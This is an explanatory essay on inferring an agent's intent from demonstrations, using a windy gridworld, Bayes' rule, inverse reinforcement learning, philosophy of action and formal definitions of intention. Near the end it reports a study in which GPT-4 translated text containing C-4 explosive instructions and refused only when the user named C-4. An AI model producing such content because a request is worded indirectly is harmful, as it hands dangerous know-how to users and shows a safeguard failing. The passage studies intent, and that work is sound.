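# Telling Deliberate Action from Accident: What a Demonstration Shows About an Agent's Intent

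## The problem: an agent enters a hazard, and an observer asks why

Intent inference means working out what an agent was trying to do, given a record of what it did. An agent here is anything that selects among possible actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot, or a character in a simulation. People infer one another's intent all the time with little effort, and roboticists have spent more than two decades looking for ways to make a machine do the same.

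If a robot drives to a charger and stays there, few observers will disagree about its goal. The goal is harder to infer from a record in which something goes wrong, because the outcome may have little to do with what the agent was trying to do.

### An agent on a windy grid

A robot stands on a grid three tiles high and five wide, at the left end of the middle row. It can charge its battery on a yellow tile at the right end of the same row. Three tiles in the bottom row are red, which marks them as lava.

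| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | | | | | |
| Middle row | start | | | | yellow |
| Bottom row | | red | red | red | |

At each step the robot picks up, down, left or right. It moves that way nine times in ten, and otherwise a gust of wind pushes it one tile down. The robot picks right and moves to column 2. It picks right again, but a gust pushes it onto the red lava tile below. The record ends there. An observer who saw all of this, including each direction the robot picked, has to say whether it meant to end up on the lava.

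If we know only that the robot is now standing on red, at least four explanations are possible. It may have wanted the lava. It may have slipped, meaning that it chose one movement and chance produced another. It may have made a mistake, moving as it chose but acting on a false belief, such as that red tiles are harmless. Or it may have known about the wind and the lava and taken a risk on the short route. The top row is safer, since a gust there drops the robot only as far as the middle row, but reaching the charger that way takes two extra moves. These explanations can overlap, since a robot that risks the short route and is blown into the lava has also slipped.

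The grid is a simplified version of one that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) use to introduce the problem in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. Their agent also heads for a yellow tile in a downward wind, and they ask what task it was attempting. They argue that a reasonable observer will answer "reach the yellow tile while avoiding the red tiles", although the agent in their figure never manages it. In the slides for a talk on the same work, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2020) ask whether the agent intended to touch the red tile, and answer "Probably Not". The "probably" is warranted because behaviour can make one reading much more likely than another without ruling out the other.

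### What hangs on the answer

Suppose someone wants a second robot to do the same job. If they copy the first robot's path tile by tile, the second robot will walk into the lava. Copying the directions the first robot chose works better, but only while the charger stays where it is. Someone who understands the task can plan a new route on any grid, and can send the second robot along the top row even though the first never went there. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) have this use in mind in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* when they describe demonstrations as a natural way to specify a task. A person shows the robot what to do and software works out how to behave from the demonstration, so if the software mistakes an accident for a deliberate action, it will treat the accident as part of the job.

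Someone who wants to help the robot also needs to know why it entered the hazard, because the right help depends on the reason. A guard rail would help a robot that slipped, while a robot that did not know what red meant only needs to be told. A warning adds nothing for a robot that took a calculated risk, because it already knows what red means, and a guard rail would obstruct a robot that wanted to reach the lava. *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) gives the example of a car turning at a busy intersection. The car should infer both what the other drivers and the pedestrians intend and what they assume. A pedestrian may assume that two vehicles will not enter the intersection at the same time. A car that works out where the pedestrian is going but misses this assumption can still be surprised when the pedestrian steps off the kerb.

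Another observer is a newcomer who doesn't yet know the rules and hopes to learn them by watching. If the robot stepped on red deliberately, red tiles might be safe or even worth visiting, but if the wind blew it there, the landing isn't evidence of either. The newcomer can also learn from robots that never touch red. A robot that takes the long way round through the top row probably has a reason to avoid something.

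### States, actions and chance

Researchers usually describe such situations with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making choices when outcomes depend partly on chance. Each part of the model corresponds to something on the grid.

A state, written s, is the situation at one moment. On the grid, it is the tile the robot occupies. An action, written a, is what the agent selects at a step. On the grid, it is the direction the robot picks, which can differ from the direction it moves. At its second step, the robot picked "right" but moved down. Most of what an observer can say about intent depends on distinguishing the action from the movement.

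The dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that an agent in state s that selects action a will arrive in state s′. If a robot in the middle row of column 2 picks right, it moves to the next tile to the right with probability 0.9 and to the red tile below with probability 0.1. If it picks down, it moves to the red tile with probability 1, because the wind also pushes down. The name "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

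Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that the same model describes a game for one and a half players. In each round, the agent chooses an action, and then the environment draws an outcome at random. The environment counts as half a player because its outcomes follow fixed odds, not a strategy for winning.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s). Examples are "always pick right in the middle row" and "pick right most of the time and otherwise pick at random". Policies with some randomness, like the second, are often better models of real agents. As Vazquez-Chanlatte observes, acting perfectly may take superhuman precision and consistency, so using a model that assumes perfection will lead us to misinterpret human behaviour.

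The remaining part of a Markov decision process is the reward function, which gives each state a numerical score. The agent is assumed to try to maximise the total score of the states along its path. Because of the wind, it can only maximise the average total it expects. If yellow scores 10, red scores −50 and every other tile scores 0, the robot has reason to head for the charger and keep off the lava. If red scores 0 instead, it no longer has any reason to keep off the lava. Asking what the robot wanted then means asking which scores best explain the directions it chose.

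### Rewards and task specifications

A goal can be written down as a reward function or as a task specification, which is a rule that sorts whole courses of behaviour into those that do the task and those that do not. Formally, a specification is a set of sequences of actions and resulting states. For example, "avoid lava" is the set of all sequences that never touch a red tile. "Reach yellow and avoid lava" is the overlap of two such sets, so it is easy to see how specifications combine.

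A task can also depend on what the agent has already done. In an example that runs through Vazquez-Chanlatte's work, the grid also has blue water tiles and brown drying tiles, and an agent that has stepped in water must dry off before it recharges. Whether it may enter the yellow recharging tile depends on where it has been, and a score attached to that tile alone cannot express this. A modeller can fix this by adding whether the agent is wet to the state, but an observer who does not yet know the task does not know which facts about the past to add.

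A specification does not rank the behaviours it accepts. The short route and the top-row route both count as reaching the charger without touching lava. The ranking comes from the dynamics, because a robot that sets out along the top row is more likely to complete the task. Preferences about risk can therefore change with the dynamics while the definition of success stays the same.

Rewards are more fragile in this respect. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fitted a reward function to demonstrations of recharging while avoiding lava, in a model where each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.69. On the original grid, an agent maximising the fitted reward avoided the lava and reached a charger. They then removed one charging tile without changing the reward function, and the highest-reward route ran through the lava to a different charger. The task was the same, but the reward function had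 encoded it only in combination with the original layout.

Specifications are hard to write, even for experts, and a yes-or-no rule cannot directly express a goal such as "run as fast as possible". Randomness in the dynamics sometimes makes up for this second limitation. If a runner risks falling into a losing position at every moment, the task "win the race" already gives the runner a reason to hurry.

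### Demonstrations and labelled examples

A demonstration is a record of an agent's behaviour as it attempts a task, whether or not it succeeds. A labelled example is a record that someone has marked as a success or a failure at the task. The robot's two steps could serve as either, but a learner would infer very different things from them in each case.

Suppose a judge marks the record "failure" and hands it to a learner that knows nothing about wind. The learner can conclude little more than that this behaviour does not do the task. Red might be forbidden, column 2 might be forbidden, or the robot might have been supposed to take more than two steps. Further labels narrow the possibilities slowly. Vazquez-Chanlatte gives a small example with strings of letters in place of paths, three marked right and three marked wrong. The candidate rules are simple machines that read a string and accept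 or reject it. Twelve machines with two internal states agree with all six labels, and so do 2,243 machines with three internal states.

A learner without the label can instead be told that the robot was trying to do something and how the wind behaves. It can then ask what goal would lead a robot that knew those odds to pick right twice. Picking down would certainly have taken the robot to the lava, so its choices suggest that it was not trying to get there. This is how an observer can recover a task from a run in which the agent never performs it, even without being told whether the run was good. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, who say in their talk that "agency is key," attribute the difference to the model of the dynamics, which comes with a demonstration but not with a labelled example.

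This gain depends on the assumption that the agent was trying to do some task, since only then does a record count as a demonstration. If the robot was moving at random, an observer who treats its path as a demonstration will infer a task that the robot never had. The observer also reaches a weaker kind of conclusion. According to classical results on learning formal languages, no learner can identify a rule of this family with certainty from positive examples alone. Vazquez-Chanlatte's learner instead spreads degrees of belief over many possible tasks, in the hope that most of the belief will fall on the right one.

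### Bayes' rule in odds form

Degrees of belief need a rule for changing them. For two rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The factor on the far right is the prior odds, or how many times more probable A was than B before the evidence came in. The middle factor is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B. Their product is the posterior odds.

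Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives a medical example in which one student in five has a certain illness, so the prior odds of sick to healthy are 1 to 4. A test comes out positive for 90% of sick students and 30% of healthy ones, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. The posterior odds for a student who tests positive are therefore 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting students gives the same figure. Out of 100 students, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 positive results belong to sick students.

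The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a test that came out positive for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy would be equally strong evidence. Any factor that multiplies both probabilities by the same amount cancels, such as the probability of a gust of wind that is equally likely whatever the robot wants.

Bayes' rule also guards against confusing two probabilities. Even if a robot that wants to be on lava and stands right next to it will almost certainly end up there, it does not follow that a robot on lava almost certainly wanted to be there. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule*, a chapter written with the law in mind, describes the switch between those two probabilities as transposing the conditional, and notes that lawyers know the incorrect version as the prosecutor's fallacy. To make the switch correctly, the observer needs prior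 odds, in this case some idea of how common lava-seeking robots are. The rule does not supply these odds, so two observers who start from different ones can both apply it correctly and still disagree.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning expresses the observer's question mathematically. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, according to a LessWrong overview, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) developed three algorithms for it. Two are for an observer who knows the agent's whole policy, and one is for the more realistic case of an observer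 who has seen only some of its paths. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, acquiring a skill from an expert and finding out what a natural system is optimising. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) pursued the first, with driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down by hand. Ng and Russell also identified a problem that has persisted in the field, that a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero on every tile fits any behaviour, because every path then scores the same. To choose among reward functions, they preferred those under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin. Ramachandran and Amir later used a Bayesian method, which combines prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions to give each possible reward function a probability.

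## Accident, mistake, risk and intention

An observer needs a definition of intention before estimating the probability that the robot meant to enter the lava. Philosophers have studied what intention is since the 1950s, mostly with human examples, and computer scientists have since tried to turn their answers into definitions that a program can apply.

### One event, several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man moving a pump handle up and down. He is pumping water, contracting certain muscles and tapping out a rhythm. All three descriptions fit the same movements, but he may intend only the pumping. Anscombe's test was to ask him why he is doing each thing. He can give a purpose for pumping, such as filling a cistern, but if he answers that he hadn't noticed the rhythm, he is not tapping it out intentionally.

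Whether an event was intentional depends on how we describe it. Suppose the wind has dropped, and a robot in the bottom left corner of the grid chooses to move right, onto the red tile next to it. "It moved right" and "it entered the lava" describe the same event. If the robot mistook the lava for red paint, it moved right intentionally but entered the lava unintentionally.

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, Davidson (2001) used this point to argue that an event is a person's action if they did it intentionally under at least one description. In his example, someone who spills coffee on purpose has acted. Someone who tips out coffee, thinking it is tea, spills the coffee unintentionally but has still acted, because they meant to empty the cup. If the coffee spills because someone else jogs their hand, they have not acted.

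A robot that steps onto red because it wants lava is like the person who tips out the coffee on purpose, and a robot that mistakes the red for paint is like the person who thinks the cup holds tea. The robot that chose to go right before a gust pushed it down is harder to place, because it was doing something intentionally. Davidson discusses a similar case, in which a man on his way to breakfast trips over the edge of a rug. The man is walking to the dining room intentionally, but his tripping is a separate event that the walk caused, not another description of the walk. In the same way, choosing to go right was the robot's action, and its fall onto the lava was a further event that the choice and the gust together caused. We can still say that the robot got itself onto the lava, much as Davidson says that the man tripped himself, but neither did so intentionally.

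Alvarez and Hyman (1998) reject Davidson's definition in *Agents and their actions*, arguing that some human actions are not intentional under any description. The dispute matters little to an observer of hazards, who asks whether the action was intentional under one particular description, "entered the lava".

### Mistake and accident

*A Plea for Excuses* (Austin, 1956) distinguishes "by mistake" from "by accident", which people often use interchangeably, with a story about a man whose donkey grazes in the same field as his neighbour's. In the first version, the man takes a dislike to his donkey and decides to shoot it, but he mistakes his neighbour's donkey for his own and shoots that one. In the second, he aims at the right donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he hits his neighbour's. Austin leaves readers to decide how the man should explain himself to his neighbour. Most will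 say that he shot the donkey by mistake in the first version and by accident in the second.

The narrator shoots by mistake when the bullet goes where he aimed it but he is wrong about whose donkey he is shooting. In an accident, he is right about the donkeys, but something changes between his choice and its result. On the grid, a robot that thinks red is paint makes a mistake, while one caught by a gust has an accident.

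Real cases often combine accident and mistake. Austin quotes an 1874 manslaughter trial, *Regina v. Finney*, in which an asylum attendant had scalded a patient to death in the bath. The attendant said that a colleague's question had distracted him, and that he had not intended to turn on the hot water but had mistaken the tap. His barrister called the death an accident. Both words fit, because a mistake about the tap led to a death that the attendant did not want. Austin advises against asking whether "it" was a mistake or an accident when a mistake has resulted in an accident.

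The attendant could also have paid more attention. Austin's example of inadvertence is a walker who means to go down a path and crushes a snail by not watching each step closely enough to avoid it. How closely people should watch their steps depends on how much harm a misstep could do, and Austin observes that we accept inadvertence as an excuse for treading on a snail but not on a baby. A robot that knows what lava does but rolls on without checking the colour of the next tile is careless in this way.

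Austin also separates acting intentionally from acting deliberately. In his example, a man walking along a cliff feels a sudden impulse to push his companion over, and does. He acts intentionally but not deliberately, because he never stopped to ask whether to do it. By the same reasoning, a robot that swerves onto the lava on impulse enters it intentionally, even without planning.

### Deviant causes and guidance

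Davidson also had a theory of intentional action, in which a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it together justify the action from the agent's point of view and cause it. The theory requires them to cause the action because people have reasons that they don't act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to the barber for a haircut. He would also like a bottle of cream soda, and believes he could get one there. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but only his desire for a haircut made him go. Similarly, a robot might like lava but have taken the middle row only to reach the charger.

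Davidson found a case that this theory does not handle. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief would justify letting go, and they caused him to do so, yet he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

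A causal chain can also deviate after the agent has acted. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted the death and caused it, but we would hesitate to say that he killed the victim intentionally. One promising remedy is to require that events roughly follow the agent's plan, since the gunman had not planned a stampede. This requirement helps less with the climber, whose hands opened just as they would have if he had let go on purpose. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right way for a desire and a belief to cause an action.

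Harry Frankfurt replied in 1978 that whether a movement is an action depends on what happens during it, not on what caused it. In his view, a movement is an action when it is under the agent's guidance, meaning that the agent is ready to correct it if something interferes. He gave the example of a driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car is still under the driver's guidance because the driver is prepared and able to intervene.

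The climber has no such control over his hands. Other philosophers have proposed a similar test, asking whether the movement would have changed to suit the circumstances. If the rope had been stickier, someone letting go on purpose would have opened their hands further to release it, but the unnerved climber would not have.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that the climber and the pigs both trouble us because the person lacks control. Di Nucci concludes that philosophers should stop repairing the causal theory and build on guidance instead. Some defenders of the causal theory have adopted the idea of guidance by requiring the agent's intention to keep steering the movement after it starts. Di Nucci replies that control does not have to come from that kind of mental state. Both sides agree that an agent in control of a movement would correct it if it went wrong,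 which is the useful point for someone watching a robot.

An observer can test this by putting an obstacle in the robot's way. A robot that was heading right on purpose will steer round it, but a robot that a gust was carrying down onto red will not try to get past it. Frankfurt's driver also shows why one recording may not be enough. If a robot rolls slowly down a slope onto lava without correcting its course, it may be unable to stop, or it may be content with where it is going.

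Guidance shows whether the robot was acting, but not which results it was trying to achieve. For example, a driver who guides a car also wears out its tyres, but is not trying to.

### Eight ways into the lava

The cases so far can be ordered from an agent that wants to be in the hazard to one that has no choice about being there. The last column of the table gives the nearest category in the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, a person causes a result purposely if causing it is their conscious object, and knowingly if they are practically certain that they will cause it. They cause it recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk.

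| How the robot enters | What happens | Nearest legal category |
|---|---|---|
| As an end | The robot likes lava and goes to stand on it | Purpose |
| As a means | The robot's charging contacts have iced up, and it crosses lava to thaw them | Purpose |
| As a foreseen side effect | The quickest way to the charger crosses lava, and the robot accepts the damage | Knowledge |
| By taking a known risk | The robot takes the middle row, knowing that a gust may push it onto red | Recklessness, if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable |
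| By carelessness | The robot knows what lava does but doesn't check where it is going | Negligence |
| By mistake | The robot takes the red for paint | Negligence if it should have known better, otherwise none |
| By a slip | The robot picks right, and a gust that it had no reason to expect pushes it down | None |
| By a push | The robot is parked on the charger, and another machine shoves it onto red | None |

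In the windy grid, a robot in column 2 of the middle row has three more moves to make, each from a tile with lava below it. Its chance of escaping the wind on all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so a robot that sticks to this route knowingly accepts about a 27% chance of ending up on the lava. That is well short of practical certainty but too large to overlook. Whether the robot is reckless also depends on what it stands to gain. A robot carrying urgent medicine might be justified in taking the risk.

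Courts and observers of intent sort cases for different reasons. A court is deciding how much to blame someone, and for many crimes it makes no difference whether the person caused the harm purposely or knowingly. An observer is trying to predict what the robot will do next, so the difference between a means and a foreseen side effect matters a great deal. A robot that only tolerates lava on the way to its goal will change course if someone builds an easier route around the lava, but a robot that needs the lava to reach its goal will not.

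### Is a foreseen effect an intended one?

Some lawyers extend the word "intent" to side effects that are almost certain to follow from what a person directly intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes this legal notion as indirect intent. By this standard, someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it intends to kill the people on board, even if their deaths don't help the plan.

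In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that people do not intend every effect they expect their actions to have. He compared two bomber pilots. Terror Bomber means to kill children in order to frighten the enemy into surrender. Strategic Bomber means to destroy a munitions factory, and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the same deaths, but only Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children. He will also reject any other plan that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, because it would spoil the attack. If he learns that the children have moved, he will change his target, while Strategic Bomber will still bomb the factory. Bratman argued that intention and expectation are different states of mind because only intention guides further planning in these ways.

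The same differences separate two robots that cross lava on the way to a charger, one to thaw its contacts and the other only to take a short cut. Unlike the second robot, the first has to work out how long to stand on the lava, will reject any plan that involves cooling the lava first, and will change its route to follow the lava if someone moves it.

One objection is that Strategic Bomber considers and chooses a whole package, which includes the children's deaths as well as the explosion, so it seems that he must intend everything in it. Bratman answered that a sensible person has to weigh the whole package when deciding, but need not intend all of it. Strategic Bomber is still responsible for the deaths, and someone can condemn him for them without saying that he intended them.

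Ordinary speakers apply the word "intentionally" less neatly. For *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe gave short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one story, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit, and the harm follows. Of the people who read this story, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read a version in which the programme would help the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent. Only 23% of them said that he helped it intentionally.

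The chairman has the same goal in both stories and knows just as much about the side effect, so the difference in the answers comes from whether the effect is good or bad. Philosophers still disagree about why. Knobe took the result to show that moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. Others think that people want to blame the chairman and say "intentionally" because it is the strongest word available. Either way, when bystanders are asked whether a robot entered the lava intentionally, their answers may depend on how bad the outcome was. They may say yes if the robot ruins itself on a short cut through lava but no if it takes the same short cut through harmless mud, even though its only goal in both cases is to reach the charger.

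### Intention as a calculation

Computer scientists need a definition of intention that they can apply to any agent whose options and preferences they can write down. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers one for an agent that has beliefs about what its actions will cause and assigns a numerical utility to each possible outcome.

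On one account, an agent intended an action if it had at least one alternative and expected no alternative to give it more utility. By the first condition, Davidson's climber did not let go intentionally, because he had no other option at the moment his hands opened. This gives the right answer, but the person writing the model has to decide beforehand whether the climber had a choice, which was the original difficulty. The second condition is also strict. A robot that knowingly takes a slightly worse route, out of habit or by choosing partly at random, would not count as having intended to take it.

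Next come the outcomes. The basic idea is that if an agent did something in order to bring about an outcome, it would have had no reason to do it if the outcome had been on offer anyway. Write EU(a) for the utility that the agent expects from action a. Write EU(b, with O as under a) for the utility that it would expect from another action b if the outcomes O were somehow fixed to turn out as they would have under a. The agent does a in order to affect O if, for some alternative b,

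EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with O as under a)

and if fixing only some of the outcomes in O would not have been enough. In other words, once those outcomes are guaranteed, the agent might as well do b.

Suppose, for example, that three robots cross lava to reach a charger, and each gains 10 from charging. The short-cut robot loses 2 from touching lava but would have lost 4 by taking a longer dry route. The iced-up robot also loses 2 from touching lava, but it cannot charge until the lava's heat thaws its contacts. The lava lover gains 5 from touching lava. For the last two robots, the dry route is no longer than the lava route.

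| Robot | Lava route | Dry route | Dry route, with lava contact guaranteed | Did it intend to touch lava? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-cut | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 | No |
| Iced-up | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 | Yes, as a means |
| Lava lover | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Yes, as an end |

Guaranteeing the lava contact makes the dry route even less attractive to the short-cut robot, so the contact was not its reason for taking the lava route. It makes the dry route just as good as the lava route for the other two robots. We reach the same verdicts if we ask whether each robot would have gone the same way had the red tiles been ordinary floor. The short-cut robot would have, and would have been better off, while the other two would have had no reason to prefer that route.

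The short-cut robot's intention depends on which alternative we compare with its route. If the alternative was to stay where it was and score 0, it crossed the lava to charge, because staying would have been worth 10 if a charge had been guaranteed. If the alternative was the dry route, which also leads to a charge, it crossed the lava to avoid the longer trip. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of alternatives to the person building the model.

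An agent may have several reasons to act, each enough by itself. In an example from the same paper, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. A test that fixed one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither. To avoid this, the definition allows several outcomes to be fixed together. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set that, when fixed, removes the agent's reason to act, and that contains nothing superfluous.

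The verdict can also depend on how finely the model represents events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can reach five other people. If the model represents hitting the man and the man's death separately, the person who diverted the trolley intended the hit but not the death. If the model includes only the death, and the death stops the trolley, the person intended the death. The same thing can happen on the grid if the modeller uses one variable for both "crossed the third tile" and "touched lava". Crossing that tile is how the short-cut robot gets to the charger, so compared with staying put, it now seems to have touched the lava as a means. This is Anscombe's point again, since what the robot did was intentional under one description but not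 under the other.

### The fault that Ward and colleagues found

An observer who knows that a robot acted to affect the state of its battery also wants to know which state it was trying to bring about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner answer that the agent intends the best of the outcomes it thinks its action might have. Ward and colleagues found two faults in this definition. Under it, an agent can count as intending something it cannot influence, and the outcome it acted for can be classed as unintended.

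Their example is a program that recommends videos and scores well when its user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest score, though the program cannot make the user fall asleep. Under the older definition, when the program recommends videos, it intends the user to "watch" while asleep and does not intend the user to watch while awake.

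The same problem can arise with a charging robot. Suppose a technician fits a new battery on one day in twenty, whatever the robot has done, and a new battery is worth more than a charge. The robot crosses the lava to charge. The best possible result is a new battery, so the older definition implies that the robot crossed the lava intending to get a new battery rather than to charge.

Ward and colleagues keep the idea of guaranteeing an outcome but drop the rule about the best outcome. They also apply the guarantee only in particular settings, where a setting is one way all the chance events could turn out. On ordinary days the robot gets a charge only if it goes to the charger, so guaranteeing a charge on those days removes its reason for the trip. On the technician's days the guarantee changes nothing, so the definition leaves those days out. The robot therefore intends to charge on ordinary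 days and does not intend to get the new battery on any day. Ward and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision caused that outcome according to its own model of the world.

Intent depends on the agent's own model of the world, so a robot that mistakes red lava for paint does not intend to touch lava, even if contact was certain in reality. A robot that accepts a 27% risk of lava in the middle row does not intend contact either, because it would be no more willing to take the top row if that row were guaranteed to end in lava as well. Both formal definitions thus count lava contact as intended only if the robot wanted it as an end or a means. They do not distinguish between kinds of unintended contact, so a robot that knowingly took the risk gets the same verdict as one surprised by the wind.

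Wanting an unlikely outcome is different from accepting the risk of one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that it sounds odd to say someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win, and that "hopes" is more natural. Ward and colleagues count even an unlikely outcome as intended if the agent acted for the sake of it. They follow Hal Ashton, who argued that otherwise people could commit crimes with a low chance of success and deny that they intended anything.

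### Testing intention by changing the situation

An observer usually can't look up a robot's utilities or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have had this effect, the agent had been acting to bring about that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always responds to changes in the best possible way and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

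Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. With the coin placed directly in front of the character, the program still carried on to the end of the level, which suggests it had not been going there for the coin. A program trained with coins in many different places did change course for the coin, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it had intended to get it. They acknowledge that a full test would also have to cover combinations of outcomes, and that there are too many to try. Strictly, then, the result for the first program shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for going to the end.

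The test can mislead if the guarantee changes more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When they repeated the request and added that the user already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, this change means that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, or that it had recognised them from the start and the mention of C-4 made avoiding harm weigh more heavily against being helpful. An experimenter on the grid could face the same problem. Heating the robot before it sets out would guarantee that it suffers the effects of lava on any route, but if the robot had mistaken the red tiles for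 painted ones, the heat might also teach it what they do.

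## Why only choices are evidence of intent

When the robot on the windy grid picks right and a gust blows it onto red, only its choice to go right is evidence of what it wanted. Most people would accept this about a gust of wind, but it holds for outcomes in general, and the argument for it also shows where it stops holding.

### The argument

1. An observation is evidence about intent only if it is more probable under one intent than under another.
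2. Once the agent has selected an action, the world's response does not depend on what the agent wanted.
3. So the world's response drops out of any comparison between intents, and only the agent's choices are left.

The first premise follows from Bayes' rule, since a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The second is about how the world works. If two robots on the same tile both choose to move right, a gust is as likely to push the one that wants to reach lava as the one that wants to charge. The transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), depends on the state and the action but not on the agent's goal.

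Suppose an observer has a complete record of a path. The agent started in state s₀, selected action a₀, arrived in s₁, selected a₁, and so on. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia write the probability of such a path as a product with two factors for each step, one for the agent's choice and one for the world's response. For an agent with intent I, which follows the policy π_I, the product is

P(path | I) = π_I(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π_I(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

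The intent appears only in the policy. To compare two intents, A and B, the observer divides one product by the other. Every factor for the world's response then appears once above the line and once below it, so it cancels:

P(path | A) / P(path | B) = [π_A(a₀ | s₀) / π_B(a₀ | s₀)] × [π_A(a₁ | s₁) / π_B(a₁ | s₁)] × …

In the one-and-a-half-player game, each choice the agent makes multiplies the likelihood ratio by a factor, but the outcomes the environment draws leave it unchanged, no matter how likely or unlikely they were.

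The observer still needs to know about the wind, because a sensible robot allows for it when choosing. If a gust replaces one move in 32, a robot that takes the middle row has about a 9% risk of hitting lava over its three remaining moves, which a robot keen to charge may well accept. If a gust replaced every other move, the risk would be seven in eight, and a robot that knew this and still chose to move right would not seem to be trying to avoid the lava. So although the wind's odds cancel as a cause of what happened to the robot, the robot's beliefs about them still affect how probable each choice was.

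### The same landing, with and without the choice

Suppose the robot is in column 2 of the middle row, with red below it, and a gust replaces one move in 32. The observer is considering two hypotheses. A goal-seeker wants to charge and avoid lava, while a lava-seeker wants to be on lava. Both occasionally pick a direction that does not serve their goal, with these probabilities:

| | Right | Down | Up | Left |
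|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lava-seeker | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These figures are made up for the example, but an observer can calculate such policies from a goal and the dynamics, for instance with the principle of maximum causal entropy.

A goal-seeker picks right and lands on red with probability 0.97 × 1/32, and a lava-seeker does so with probability 0.01 × 1/32. The 1/32 cancels, so if the observer sees this, the odds are 97 to 1 against the robot having wanted the lava. The odds would be the same if the robot had picked right and moved right, because the 31/32 would cancel too.

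If the observer's camera shows where the robot is but not which direction it picked, the observer has to add up all the ways the robot could have reached the red tile. A goal-seeker picks down with probability 0.01, or picks another direction and meets a gust with probability 0.99 × 1/32, for a total of about 0.041. For a lava-seeker the total is 0.97 + 0.03 × 1/32, or about 0.971. The landing is therefore about 24 times more probable for a lava-seeker. The same event now counts for intent instead of against it, because the observer is using the landing to infer the unseen choice.

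Whether a likelihood ratio of 24 to 1 is enough to conclude that the robot wanted the lava depends on how common lava-seekers are. If one robot in 100 is a lava-seeker, the prior odds are 1 to 99, the posterior odds are about 24 to 99, and the probability that this robot wanted the lava is about 0.19. Counting robots gives the same answer. Of 10,000 robots, about 97 of the 100 lava-seekers land on the lava, and so do about 405 of the 9,900 goal-seekers, which means that most of the robots on the lava are goal-seekers.

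If someone puts the robot back on its tile and it lands on red again, the observer can multiply the odds that it wants lava by 24 a second time, provided the two entries are independent given its goal. The probability that it wants lava then rises to about 0.85.

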